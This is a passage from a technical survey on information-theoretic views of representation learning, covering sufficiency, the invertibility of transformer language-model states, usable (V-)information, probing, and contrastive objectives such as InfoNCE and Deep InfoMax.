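The narrow encoder trained to predict the class kept almost no information that a probe could use beyond what that task required. The wide encoder kept more than it needed, so training for classification does not by itself remove all unneeded information. Sevetlidis acknowledges that a low probe score does not prove that information is missing.

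### Minimal representations and new tasks

A sufficient representation can keep all the information in the input, because the input itself is always sufficient (*When sufficiency is insufficient*, 2025, a work on how brains represent probabilities). A sufficient representation is minimal if it is a function of every other sufficient representation. By the data-processing inequality, a minimal one keeps the least information about the input of any sufficient representation.

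The list of class probabilities given the input is the minimal representation that is informationally sufficient. Z can take the same value for two inputs if and only if they have the same class probabilities. For a binary label, a single number between 0 and 1 is therefore enough, however large the input. Blackwell's 1951 paper similarly replaces each observation with a vector of probabilities, one per hypothesis, and proves that this loses nothing for any decision.

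A minimal sufficient representation is unaffected by variation that leaves the class probabilities unchanged, but it can still carry information about things that are independent of the label. *When sufficiency is insufficient* therefore overstates the result when it says that such a code is unaffected by all nuisance variation. Montiel Olea and Velez, in *Representation Learning in Linear Factor Models*, analyse a model in which several measurements reflect a few hidden factors plus measurement error. A numerical outcome depends on the same factors, and all the noise is Gaussian. The expected outcome given the measurements is sufficient for every decision about the outcome, because the spread around it is the same for every input. It still carries some information about the measurement errors, because no finite set of measurements can average them out completely. Under regularity conditions,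 that information goes to zero as the number of measurements grows.

A minimal representation keeps no extra information for a different task. The follow-up paper *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (Sevetlidis, 2026) covers the case where the data stay the same but the loss changes. If the new loss requires every distinction the old one did and at least one more, a representation that was minimal for the old loss is insufficient for the new one. No predictor trained on the frozen representation can make up for this, however complex. For log loss, the penalty is H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X), which is the label information the encoder discarded. In the example with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95, this is the 0.17 bits that had no effect on accuracy.

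Changing the label can do more damage. In the ten-bit example, the first bit alone is a minimal sufficient representation, but it leaves 50% error when the task changes to predicting the second. The same risk applies to contrastive learning, which trains an encoder by comparing different views of the same input, often before anyone has chosen a task.

In his first paper, Sevetlidis tests a change of label on wildlife photographs from iNaturalist. The sample covers 277 species in 106 genera and 40 families, with 30 training images per species. He started from ResNet-18, an image network already trained on ImageNet, and trained versions of it further to predict family, genus or species. The representation had either 64 or 512 numbers. Linear probes on the frozen encoders gave these accuracies, averaged over five runs.

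| Encoder | Family | Genus | Species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on families, 64 numbers | 82.3% | 51.7% | 31.5% |
| Trained on families, 512 numbers | 78.9% | 61.8% | 42.9% |
| Trained on species, 64 numbers | 76.9% | 66.6% | 51.5% |
| Trained on species, 512 numbers | 78.1% | 67.7% | 54.2% |
| ImageNet training only | 74.6% | 62.4% | 46.2% |

The 64-number encoder trained on families was the best at recognising families and, of these five, the worst at recognising species. Its species accuracy was well below the network's before family training. Part of that difference could come from its smaller size, but the species-trained encoder of the same size reached 51.5% species accuracy. Even when Sevetlidis supplied the correct family, so that the probe only had to choose among that family's species, accuracy was 36.6% for the small family encoder, compared with 49.8% for the large family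 encoder and 62.5% for the large species encoder.

The family scores are a less reliable measure of what each encoder kept, because they also depend on how the probe is trained and used. With the large species encoder, a probe trained on families reached 78.1% accuracy. When Sevetlidis instead trained a probe on species and summed its probabilities within each family, family accuracy rose to 81.4%, close to the best score in the table, even though the representation was the same.

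## Information that is present but that a classifier cannot use

A classifier can have high error even when the encoder preserves everything the input reveals about the label, because most classifiers can use information only when it is arranged in certain ways. Language models are an extreme case. In exact arithmetic, their internal states preserve the entire prompt both before and after training, so the amount of information cannot explain why training makes them more accurate. The explanation has to involve how a particular classifier can use that information.

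### Invertible encoders and linear probes

As the ten-bit example showed, an invertible encoder does not change the Bayes error or the amount of information about the label, because the best classifier can undo the encoder and then apply the best rule for the original input.

A linear probe can't always use the information in a representation. It compares a weighted sum of the representation's numbers with a threshold, so its error depends on where the encoder puts each input. Suppose X is spread evenly between −2 and 2, and the label is 1 when X is more than 1 away from zero. A linear rule that sees only X has a single threshold and gets at least 25% of inputs wrong. If the encoder outputs both X and X², a linear rule can make no errors by checking whether X² exceeds 1, even though X² is computed from X and adds no information about the label.

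An invertible encoder can also greatly increase a classifier's error. In the ten-bit example, suppose the encoder randomly shuffles the 1,024 possible inputs. A lookup table could undo the shuffle, so the Bayes error is still zero. But linear rules can produce fewer than 10²⁴ labelings of the 1,024 strings, while there are about 10³⁰⁶ ways to label half of them 1. A counting argument then shows that for more than 99% of shuffles, every linear rule misclassifies over 30% of inputs. Shuffling is artificial, but the invertible image encoders of Tschannen and colleagues show that a trained network can have a similar effect.

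### Language models keep the whole prompt

A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most language models are decoder-only transformers. At each layer, these networks compute a list of numbers, called a state, for each token, using only that token and the ones before it. The model predicts the next token from the last token's state at the final layer. Here, that state is the representation Z of the prompt X.

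Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, any two different prompts give a transformer different last-token states. This holds even though several parts of a transformer lose information when considered on their own. Layer normalisation, for example, rescales its input and so gives the same output for many different inputs. The theorem makes four main assumptions and covers a network with random initial weights and the same network after any finite number of training steps.

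- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- Every component is a real-analytic function of the weights, which means that a power series describes it exactly near each point. Attention, layer normalisation (with a small positive constant in the denominator) and smooth activation functions such as GELU and tanh meet this condition. ReLU, which has a corner at zero, doesn't.
- The initial weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian or uniform one.
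- Training consists of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. The choice of training examples for each step doesn't matter.

The proof takes two different prompts and lets h(θ) be the squared distance between their states when the network has weights θ. Since h is real-analytic, it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve has no area. One choice of weights that gives the prompts different states rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token, the network can pass on that token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. Otherwise, an attention head can copy the token at the first position where they differ into the last state. Random weights have zero probability of landing in a set with no volume. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any pair shares a state is also zero.

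The argument for random weights still applies after each step of training, which could otherwise move the weights into one of these exceptional sets. A gradient step changes θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η is the step size. Nikolaou and colleagues show that this map can stretch or bend a region of weight space but cannot flatten a region with volume into a set with zero volume. The weights therefore still have a density after each step.

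Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the result to each layer separately and to other smooth training methods, such as Adam. His guarantee doesn't cover the common practices of clipping weights or gradients and training in low-precision arithmetic. One can also build an exception by hand, by giving two tokens identical embeddings, so that swapping one for the other leaves every state unchanged.

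Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in real models. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other text collections and Python code, and compared the last-token states of all 5 billion pairs. They counted a pair as a collision if the distance between its states was below one millionth, and found none in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. In a harder test, they took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting states. They again found no collisions in GPT-2 Small or Gemma 3 1B, among more than 343 billion pairs per model. No search could come close to covering all prompts, since single-token prompts alone form 34 billion pairs with Gemma's vocabulary.

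### Why this cannot explain accuracy

If no two prompts share a state, the state determines the prompt. Then H(X|Z) = 0, and

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z) = H(X)

This holds both before and after training. The state also keeps all the information the prompt has about any label, so the Bayes error from Z equals the Bayes error from X. A transformer with random weights is no worse than a trained one by any of these measures.

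The first two of the four terms in a trained classifier's error, which concern Bayes error, are therefore the same for both networks. The trained network can only do better on the other two, which are the limits of the classifier family and the difficulty of learning a good classifier within it. Its advantage also doesn't come from discarding the information in the prompt that is irrelevant to the label, since its state still contains all of it. Estimators that show such a network compressing its input during training must be measuring something other than exact mutual information.

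The equality I(X;Z) = H(X) requires states made of exact real numbers, and computers round them. A state of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts than that once prompts are 4,000 tokens long, so some of them must share a state. Most of these prompts are gibberish, and the collision tests suggest that ordinary text is safe at normal precision. Von Strauss found no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models when he rounded the states to 8 bits, but he did find a small number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. (Nikolaou and colleagues found none when they stored the weights at 4 bits, but rounding the weights doesn't restrict the states in the same way.)

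States can also become too close to distinguish. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that for certain pairs of prompts, identical except that one repeats the last token, the final states get closer as the prompts get longer, until the difference is too small for the computer's arithmetic to record. The two states still differ in theory, as the injectivity theorem requires, but the computer stores them as the same numbers, so no program that reads them can tell the prompts apart.

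A difference that the computer records may still be of little use to a classifier. *TIDE* (2026) measured the distances between the states of selected pairs of tokens in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, placing each pair in 250 template sentences. For these pairs, the average distance stayed small in all but the last few layers. A later layer could separate such close states only by reacting strongly to very small differences, which would also magnify small disturbances in its other inputs. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) uses a more practical criterion, calling a model invertible only if someone can actually find a function that recovers the input.

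### Measuring what a classifier can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed the definition of information to take the classifier into account. They start from a predictive family V, the set of classifiers that someone is able or willing to use. Each classifier f in V takes a representation z and gives a probability f[z](y) to every label y. It must also be possible to ignore z and give the same probabilities every time. The uncertainty that remains for this family is the lowest average log loss that any of its members achieves:

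H_V(Y|Z) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[z](y)]

The usable information, or V-information, is the reduction in uncertainty that the representation makes possible:

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z)

Here H_V(Y) is the lowest log loss that classifiers in V can achieve without the representation. It equals the ordinary entropy H(Y) if classifiers in V can output any fixed set of probabilities, as most can. In that case, V-information never exceeds label information, and the two are equal if V contains every possible classifier.

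Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, is a simple example. Suppose the representation consists of two fair bits and the label is 1 when they differ. The representation contains 1 bit of information about the label, but the V-information for logistic regression is zero because its best prediction is 50% for every input. Adding the product of the two bits to the representation raises the V-information to 1 bit, even though the product can be calculated from the original bits.

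This example also shows that V-information doesn't determine error. The best linear rule has an error of 25%, as before, even though the V-information is zero. Fano's inequality would require an error of 50% for 1 bit of remaining uncertainty about a balanced binary label, so it doesn't hold when H_V(Y|Z) replaces H(Y|Z).

An upper bound does survive. Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, use the fact that when a classifier's first choice is wrong, it has given the true label a probability of at most one half. Each mistake therefore adds at least 1 bit to the total log loss, and the error rate cannot exceed the average log loss in bits. For a family that can output any fixed probabilities, it follows that

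lowest error within V ≤ H(Y) − I_V(Z→Y)

More usable information therefore lowers the upper bound on the error of the family's best classifier. More information about the label doesn't guarantee this unless the family contains a classifier that can use it.

### How computation can create usable information

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with RSA, an encryption system in which anyone can know the key for encrypting messages but only the recipient has the key for decrypting them. Someone with unlimited computing power could work out the original text from the encrypted message and the encryption key. The encrypted message and the decrypted text therefore have the same mutual information with a label such as the text's topic.

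Now let V be a family of ordinary text classifiers. They can't break the encryption, so I_V(X→Y) is close to zero. They can recognise the topic of plain text, so I_V(t(X)→Y) is much higher. Decryption has increased the usable information without adding any information about the label. The data-processing inequality would rule out this increase if it applied to V-information.

The increase depends on which computations the classifiers in V can't perform. Suppose V also contained, for every text classifier, a second classifier that decrypts the message and then applies the first. The encrypted message would then be at least as useful as the plain text, and decrypting it in advance would bring no benefit. Similarly, an encoder is most useful to a classifier that can't perform the encoder's computation. A linear probe may depend on the encoder entirely, while a large network with enough training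 data might reach the same accuracy from the raw input.

Unlike mutual information, V-information also depends on which variable is used to predict the other. Cryptographers rely on functions that are believed to be easy to compute but hard to reverse. If h is such a function and V contains only efficient algorithms, X is very useful for predicting h(X), but h(X) is of little use for predicting X.

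Another advantage of V-information is that researchers can estimate it from a limited sample. The estimate replaces the true averages with averages over N examples and finds the classifier in V with the lowest log loss on them. Xu and colleagues prove that if the logarithms of all predicted probabilities lie between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

estimation error ≤ 4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

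R is the Rademacher complexity of the family's log losses, which measures how well they can match random noise in a sample of size N. It typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but is larger for more flexible families. With B = 5 and 95% confidence, the second term is 0.39 bits for 10,000 examples and 0.04 bits for a million. The guarantee is therefore loose for small samples, and it is of little use for a family flexible enough to memorise the data. Still, it doesn't require knowing the true distribution of X and Y, and the number of dimensions affects it only through the complexity of the family.

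### Training an encoder for a particular family

The information bottleneck treats a representation and any invertible rearrangement of it as equally good. Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, point out that it therefore has no preference for a representation that a linear classifier can separate over one in which the classes are tangled together. Their alternative replaces both of the bottleneck's information terms with V-information. The encoder minimises

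−I_V(Z→Y) + β × (average V-information about arbitrary labels within a class)

The first term rewards information about the label that the family V can use. A representation that maximises this information is called V-sufficient. With such a representation, some classifier in V reaches the lowest log loss that the family can achieve with any representation.

The second term penalises nuisance information that the family can use. For example, we can randomly assign each cat picture in the training data to group A or group B. If a classifier in V can predict the groups, the representation contains details that distinguish one cat from another, which a classifier could use to memorise the training examples. The penalty averages over all such groupings in every class. A V-sufficient representation with the lowest possible penalty is V-minimal.

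In practice, Dubois and colleagues attach several classifiers of the same design to the encoder. One learns to predict the real labels, and the encoder learns to make this easier. The others, usually three or four for each class, learn to predict fixed random groupings. Training reverses the gradients from these classifiers, so the encoder learns to make their task harder.

This penalty can be much weaker than a penalty on I(X;Z). Suppose a representation has two coordinates and the classifiers can use only the first. The second coordinate can then hold every detail of the input without increasing this penalty, whereas the ordinary bottleneck would penalise all of that information. The penalty is stricter with ordinary linear classifiers, because they can separate any two distinct points. For a deterministic encoder, it then reaches zero only if all inputs of the same class have the same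 representation.

Dubois and colleagues prove that if a representation is V-minimal and V-sufficient, every classifier in the family V that fits the training data as well as possible also has the lowest achievable test loss. The theorem assumes that the input determines the label, and it applies only to representations that meet both conditions exactly.

To see what happens when the conditions are met only approximately, the team trained encoders on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then searched for classifiers that did well on the training data but as badly as possible on the test data. The table gives the test log loss of the worst classifier and of an average one.

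| How the encoder was trained | Worst classifier | Average classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 10.23 | 4.62 |
| Weight decay | 10.25 | 4.96 |
| Dropout | 1.90 | 1.49 |
| Approximate penalty on I(X;Z) | 1.82 | 1.76 |
| Decodable information bottleneck | 1.41 | 1.38 |

Without regularisation, even the average classifier had a higher loss than one that gives all ten classes the same probability. Penalising input information helped considerably, but penalising usable nuisance information helped more. In another test, the team placed handwritten digits over the photographs. As β increased, the digits became harder to read from the representation, and the worst classifier's test loss fell. But raising β above about 10 also removed much of the usable information about the real labels.

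These experiments were designed to match the theory and left out common training choices that also improve generalisation. In a more standard setting, the new method did slightly worse than dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The results also concern log loss, which a method can lower much more than classification error if it mainly prevents overconfident mistakes.

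The choice of classifier family also matters. Dubois and colleagues trained encoders on CIFAR-100 for use with small neural networks of different widths. Each network did best with the encoder trained for its own width. Results were worst when a narrow network used an encoder trained for a wide one, because the narrow network couldn't separate the classes. An encoder trained to maximise ordinary label information is like one trained for an infinitely wide network, so it may be a poor choice for a linear probe.

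### Why middle layers can score best

Label information can't increase from one layer to the next, but usable information can rise and later fall. Choi and colleagues measured both effects in XLS-R, a speech model with 24 layers and 300 million parameters, trained on recordings without transcripts. Using short recordings in six languages, they trained linear probes on each layer to recognise 76 words or 99 phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. They estimated label information as H(Y) minus the probe's log loss, which for a linear probe is an estimate of V-information.

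For words, the middle layers had the highest scores. The rise towards the middle can't mean that those layers added information about the words, but the fall afterwards might mean that later layers lost some. To check, Choi and colleagues replaced the linear probe with more flexible ones. A neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units gave higher estimates. When the team instead fine-tuned all the layers above the one they were studying, in effect using the rest of the model as the probe, the estimates rose further and the peak in the middle largely disappeared. Much of the information that the linear probe missed was therefore still present, but in a form that a linear rule couldn't use.

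The peak also depended on the task. It didn't appear for phonemes, and for words it faded when the team kept only words with more recordings, which left fewer classes and more training examples for each. A layer can therefore be the best for one label and probe without being the best in general.

In the early layers, fine-tuning gave slightly lower accuracy than a linear probe but a higher estimate of label information. The two measures can rank the two methods differently because the estimate comes from log loss, which also depends on the probe's confidence.

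Choi and colleagues suggest using the margin between classes to measure how easily a linear probe can use a representation. Suppose the label is binary and balanced, and a linear function is above 0 for every example of one class and below −d for every example of the other. They show that a linear probe then underestimates the true label information by less than e^(−d) nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). When d is 5, the error is less than 0.01 bits. But doubling the function's weights also doubles d, so the bound is useful for comparing separable representations only if something limits the size of the weights, such as the length of training.

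### Recovering a layer's input

A probe can also try to reconstruct the input instead of predicting a label. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, did this for nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. A convolutional layer processes one small patch of its input at a time. For each layer, they trained a linear decoder to reconstruct these patches from the layer's output, and defined recoverability as R², the share of the patches' variance that the decoder reproduces. Because the decoder reconstructs the layer's own input rather than the original image, recoverability describes the effect of that one layer, not the network's cumulative loss up to that point.

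In seven of the nine networks, among layers whose patches cover more than one position, recoverability fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last. How much a layer had to compress its input predicted recoverability more consistently than depth did. The team measured compression as the number of dimensions needed to capture 98% of the patches' variance, divided by the number of output channels. For example, four layers of the same size in ResNet-50 had compression ratios of 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6. Their recoverabilities were 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, so the layer with the least compression had the highest recoverability.

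Training changed recoverability little. In 13 trained models, the team replaced the weights of one layer at a time with random ones and gave the layer the same patches. The models were the nine ImageNet networks and two designs trained on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Averaged across a model's layers, recoverability with trained weights was between 0.10 lower and 0.04 higher than with random weights, and it was lower in 10 of the 13 models. Training raises a network's accuracy from chance to a high level, but not by making each layer preserve more of its input in a form that a linear decoder can use.

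High recoverability doesn't always mean that a network has kept more of the image. In the last layer of VGG16, recoverability was 0.98 after training on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 after training on CIFAR-100. The gap was almost the same when the layers had random weights, so it came from the patches and not from what the trained layers did to them. Earlier layers may have already simplified the patches more for CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, leaving less to reconstruct.

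Recoverability is closer to V-information than to mutual information, because it depends on the decoder. Wider decoders recovered more from layers that compress their input, so the linear results are lower limits on what can be recovered. The team also compared R² with exact mutual information for encoders of tiny black-and-white patches, which have only 512 possible values. They had to add noise to the encoders' outputs first, because without it an encoder typically gives each patch its own output, as a transformer does with prompts, and the mutual information is then the same for every encoder. With noise and the best possible decoder, R² ranked the encoders almost exactly as mutual information did. The rankings matched less closely when the decoder was restricted.

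### What a learner can extract from data

V-information limits which classifiers someone can use, but not the computation needed to find the best one. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, include both costs. They consider all programs that assign probabilities to a dataset D within a time limit T, and choose the program P that minimises

(length of P in bits) + E[log₂ 1/P(D)]

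Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy come from describing data in two parts, first a program and then the data with the program's help. The best program is the one that minimizes the total number of bits. Its length is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract. The number of bits needed to describe the data with that program's help is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to the learner. A string of coin tosses has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes it as well as possible. A repeating pattern has little entropy and little epiplexity.

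Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity with neural networks. The simpler method adds up how far the loss on each new batch of training data lies above the final model's loss. This area under the loss curve is large if the network keeps improving for a long time. A more rigorous method trains a second network on data generated by the first and adds up the differences between their predictions. The second method takes two to ten times as long and usually gives lower values, but the two methods ranked the datasets similarly.

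One of their experiments shows the difference between epiplexity and mutual information particularly clearly. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off. A fixed rule updates each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The input was a random row of 64 cells, and the network had to predict the row after 48 updates. The first row always determines the last, so the input contains all the information about the label and the Bayes error is zero. The results still differed greatly between rules.

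| Rule | What happened during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The network quickly learned to predict the result | Low | Low |
| 30 | The network made no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | The network kept improving with more computation | Medium | High |

Epiplexity can also depend on the order of the data, which has no effect on Shannon entropy. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written with either the moves first or the final board first. The games with the board first were harder to predict and had higher epiplexity, probably because the network had to work out how the game could have led to that board. After further training, both networks solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the one trained with the board first was more accurate at judging which side was ahead.

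The same approach may explain why training on text helps with a wider range of tasks than training on images. In a comparison of web text, chess games and small images, the images contained the most total information but the lowest epiplexity. More than 99% of their information was unpredictable detail, such as exact pixel values.

Epiplexity is a property of a dataset and a computing budget, so it doesn't measure what any one representation keeps or how accurate a classifier will be. Finzi and colleagues warn that it counts all the structure a model learns, including structure irrelevant to a given task, so higher epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on that task. For example, a model trained on speech might learn a great deal about speakers' voices without getting better at transcribing their words.

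## Training encoders to maximise mutual information

InfoMax needs no labels, but taken literally it gives a deep network little to learn, because an encoder that copies its input already has the highest possible input information. Since 2018, researchers have instead mostly maximised the information shared by the representations of two views of the same input. Encoders trained this way classify images well. In experiments, much of that success came from how training arranges information, and less from how much the encoder preserves. Preserving more helps when the two views leave out something that a later task needs.

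### Two views and a critic

A view is a part or an altered version of an input, such as the top half of an image, a random crop with shifted colours, or the soundtrack of a video. One encoder computes Z₁ from the view X₁, another (often the same network) computes Z₂ from X₂, and training tries to maximise I(Z₁;Z₂). Tschannen and colleagues trace this set-up to work by Suzanna Becker and Geoffrey Hinton in 1992 and show how it relates to InfoMax. Both representations come from X, so applying the data-processing inequality twice gives

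I(Z₁;Z₂) ≤ I(X;Z₁) ≤ I(X;(Z₁,Z₂))

Increasing I(Z₁;Z₂), the information shared by the two representations, raises a lower bound on the information each retains about its input. But I(Z₁;Z₂) is also at most I(X₁;X₂), so encoding a detail that appears in only one view does not increase it. In this respect the method resembles the information bottleneck, with the second view in place of the label.

Nobody can compute I(Z₁;Z₂) exactly for real images, so training relies on a critic, a function f that scores how well two representations fit together. The most common way to use it is InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018. Take K images and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the representations of the two views of image i. For each aᵢ, the critic has to pick out its partner bᵢ from all K candidates:

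I_NCE = average over i of log [ e^f(aᵢ,bᵢ) / ((1/K) Σⱼ e^f(aᵢ,bⱼ)) ]

If the K pairs are independent, the expected value of I_NCE is at most I(Z₁;Z₂). Training adjusts the encoders and the critic together to raise I_NCE.

The sum in the denominator includes the true partner, so the fraction can't exceed K and I_NCE can't exceed log K. With a batch of 128 images, this limit is 7 bits, or 4.85 nats. Once the critic identifies every partner with near certainty, I_NCE has reached the limit, and training gains nothing from any further information the views share.

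In fact the estimate falls short even below the ceiling. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, prove a tighter limit. In bits, and writing I for the true shared information, it is

I_NCE ≤ I − log₂(1 + (2^I − 1)/K)

When the mutual information I is 2 bits, the estimate can't exceed 1.19 bits with four candidates, although four should be just enough by the log K rule. With 64 candidates, the estimate can reach 1.93 bits. When I is 7 bits and the number of candidates K is 128, the limit is about 6 bits.

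Another common bound, NWJ (after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan), has no such ceiling, but its estimates are noisier. Large values of mutual information are hard to establish by any method. Ryu and colleagues cite a theorem by McAllester and Stratos showing that a lower bound that holds with high probability for every distribution can't exceed roughly the logarithm of the sample size, or about 20 bits for a million examples.

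### Deep InfoMax

*Learning Deep Representations by Mutual Information Estimation and Maximization* (Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues, 2018) applies these ideas to images in a method called Deep InfoMax. A convolutional network turns an image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each patch, then summarises the grid in 64 numbers. The paper compares two objectives. In the whole-image version, the critic takes the summary and a complete grid and predicts whether both came from the same image. In the local version, it takes the summary and a single grid vector, and the objective averages the estimated information over all positions. Both versions also push the summaries towards a uniform distribution.

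The table gives the accuracy of a small neural network trained on the 64 numbers.

| Dataset | Whole-image objective | Local objective |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 43.2% | 67.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 20.0% | 39.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 5.0% | 31.7% |
| STL-10 (10 classes) | 28.1% | 65.9% |

The local figures are for a critic trained as an ordinary genuine-or-fake classifier. InfoNCE added another one to two points.

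Hjelm and colleagues explain the gap by the encoder's limited capacity. Under the whole-image objective, 64 numbers used to encode pixel noise in one corner count as much as 64 numbers used to encode the object. Under the local objective, encoding noise from one patch adds information about that patch only, whereas encoding the fact that the picture shows a horse adds information about many patches. Averaging over patches therefore favours information that patches share, which often includes the class. The gain depends on the label being shared in this way, so the local objective would be a poor choice if the label were the state of a single pixel.

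The team also used a separate critic to estimate how much information the encoders retained about CIFAR-10 images, and trained decoders to reconstruct the images. They measured accuracy here with a linear classifier on the 64 numbers. The adversarial autoencoder is an older method that learns by reconstructing its input.

| Training objective | Estimated input information | Similarity of reconstruction to original | Accuracy |
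|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial autoencoder | 87.5 | 0.67 | 37.8% |
| Whole image | 49.6 | 0.49 | 29.1% |
| Whole image and local | 101.7 | 0.53 | 18.6% |
| Local | 45.1 | 0.37 | 49.6% |

The encoder with the highest mutual information estimate had the lowest accuracy, and the one with the lowest estimate had the highest accuracy. The estimated amounts can't be right, because CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are far too few to establish values this large. But the reconstructions also suggest that the local encoder kept the least information about the pixels. The combined objective did much better at the network's last convolutional layer, where a linear classifier reached 57.6% accuracy, so much of its poor performance came from the final layers.

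Poor optimisation caused part of the whole-image objective's weakness. In *Mutual Information Gradient Estimation for Representation Learning*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out that a critic can estimate information accurately and still give a misleading gradient, and the encoder learns only from the gradient. They instead write the mutual information as a combination of entropies and estimate the gradient of each from samples, without a critic. With the whole-image objective, accuracy from the 64 numbers rose to 53.8% on CIFAR-10, 25.8% on CIFAR-100 and 44.9% on STL-10, compared with 43.2%, 16.5% and 34.4% for the best critic-based versions in their comparison.

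This is evidence for the InfoMax side, though all three figures are well below those of the local objective. For a deterministic encoder and continuous inputs, the exact mutual information is usually infinite, so what training maximises must depend partly on the estimator's smoothing. *Contrastive latent representation learning with denoising score matching* (2026) cites unstable training and collapsed representations as reasons to look for an alternative to critics.

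### Accuracy that changes while information does not

Tschannen and colleagues designed small experiments to separate information from everything else that affects accuracy. They cut MNIST images of handwritten digits into top and bottom halves of 392 pixels each and used the halves as the two views. They trained encoders without labels, then trained a linear classifier to recognise the digit from the representation of the top half. For comparison, a linear classifier on the raw pixels of the top half reaches about 85% accuracy, and small networks trained with labels reach about 94%. Results are averages over 20 runs.

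In the first experiment both encoders were invertible by construction, so I(Z₁;Z₂) equals I(X₁;X₂) whatever the weights are. This value is finite because neither half determines the other. Every setting of the weights therefore maximises the mutual information, and the exact objective has no gradient. Yet training the encoders with InfoNCE or NWJ raised both the estimate and the accuracy. The improvement must have come from the way these estimators fall short of the true value, which happens to favour representations that suit a linear classifier.

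The encoders mentioned earlier that did worse than raw pixels had the same invertible design. They started close to the identity function, and the team trained them to push a linear classifier's predictions towards equal probabilities for all ten digits. Together, the two experiments show that representations with maximal mutual information can be either better or worse than raw pixels.

A further experiment tested what happens when an encoder is free to discard information. It used a network that starts near the identity but need not stay invertible, and added the same random noise to both halves of each image, so that retaining the noise counts towards I(Z₁;Z₂). With the noise, the accuracy of classifying from raw pixels dropped slightly, to 84%. As training raised the estimate of I(Z₁;Z₂) and the classification accuracy, the encoder became steadily harder to invert. It strongly damped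 some directions of the input, apparently including much of the noise. A map that is hard to invert need not have lost information, so the result shows that the encoder tends to suppress details but doesn't measure a drop in mutual information.

The fourth experiment varied the critic. A bilinear critic computes aᵀWb, a weighted product of the two representations. A separable critic passes each representation through its own small network and then takes the inner product. A joint critic feeds both representations into a single network, which had about as many weights as the separable critic. The joint critic produced the highest NWJ estimates, and hence the tightest bound, but its encoders gave barely higher accuracy than raw pixels. The other two critics led to clearly higher accuracy, and the bilinear critic led to the highest even though its NWJ estimate was the lowest.

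The idea of usable information suggests a natural explanation for this result. A flexible critic can detect shared information however the encoder represents it, so training doesn't push the encoder towards a simple representation. With a bilinear critic, which can use only information that appears in products of the two representations, the encoder has to arrange the information simply, and this also helps a linear classifier.

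Lastly, the team trained a convolutional network and a fully connected one of similar size to reach the same estimate of mutual information, first 2 nats and then 4. The convolutional encoder was clearly more accurate, although the two designs do equally well when trained with labels. This comparison is weaker than the one with invertible encoders because the estimates are lower bounds, so the true values may have differed. The result shows only that the estimate doesn't predict accuracy across architectures.

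### Contrast as a measure of similarity

If information doesn't account for the success of these methods, something else has to. Tschannen and colleagues propose metric learning, an older field that trains encoders to place similar things close together. The usual training example has an anchor, a positive that should end up near it and a negative that should end up further away. Rearranging the InfoNCE formula gives

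I_NCE = log K − average over i of log(1 + Σ e^(f(aᵢ,bⱼ) − f(aᵢ,bᵢ))), summing over j ≠ i

The second term is large when some wrong candidate scores nearly as high as the true partner, or higher. If both views use the same encoder and the critic is an inner product, the loss is the multi-class K-pair loss from metric learning. In metric learning, a simple critic is an advantage because its score is meant to be a plain measure of similarity, but the same critic is a bad choice for estimating information.

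The account also explains why practitioners often deliberately choose negatives that depend on the anchor, even though InfoNCE is a lower bound on mutual information only if the negatives are independent of it. They take negatives from the same image, for instance, or from the same speaker when training on speech, because harder comparisons teach the encoder more. Some of the most effective versions of the method therefore no longer give a lower bound on mutual information. Tschannen and colleagues show in an example with Gaussian variables that the estimate can then exceed the true value.

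Metric learning explains the form of the loss, but not why two crops of one photograph should teach an encoder about categories that span thousands of photographs. It also doesn't settle how many negatives to use. Several teams found that more negatives help, while Arora and colleagues found that they can hurt, and some successful methods, such as BYOL, use none. Tschannen and colleagues present the explanation only as plausible, and their experiments use only halves of digit images.

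### What shared information leaves out

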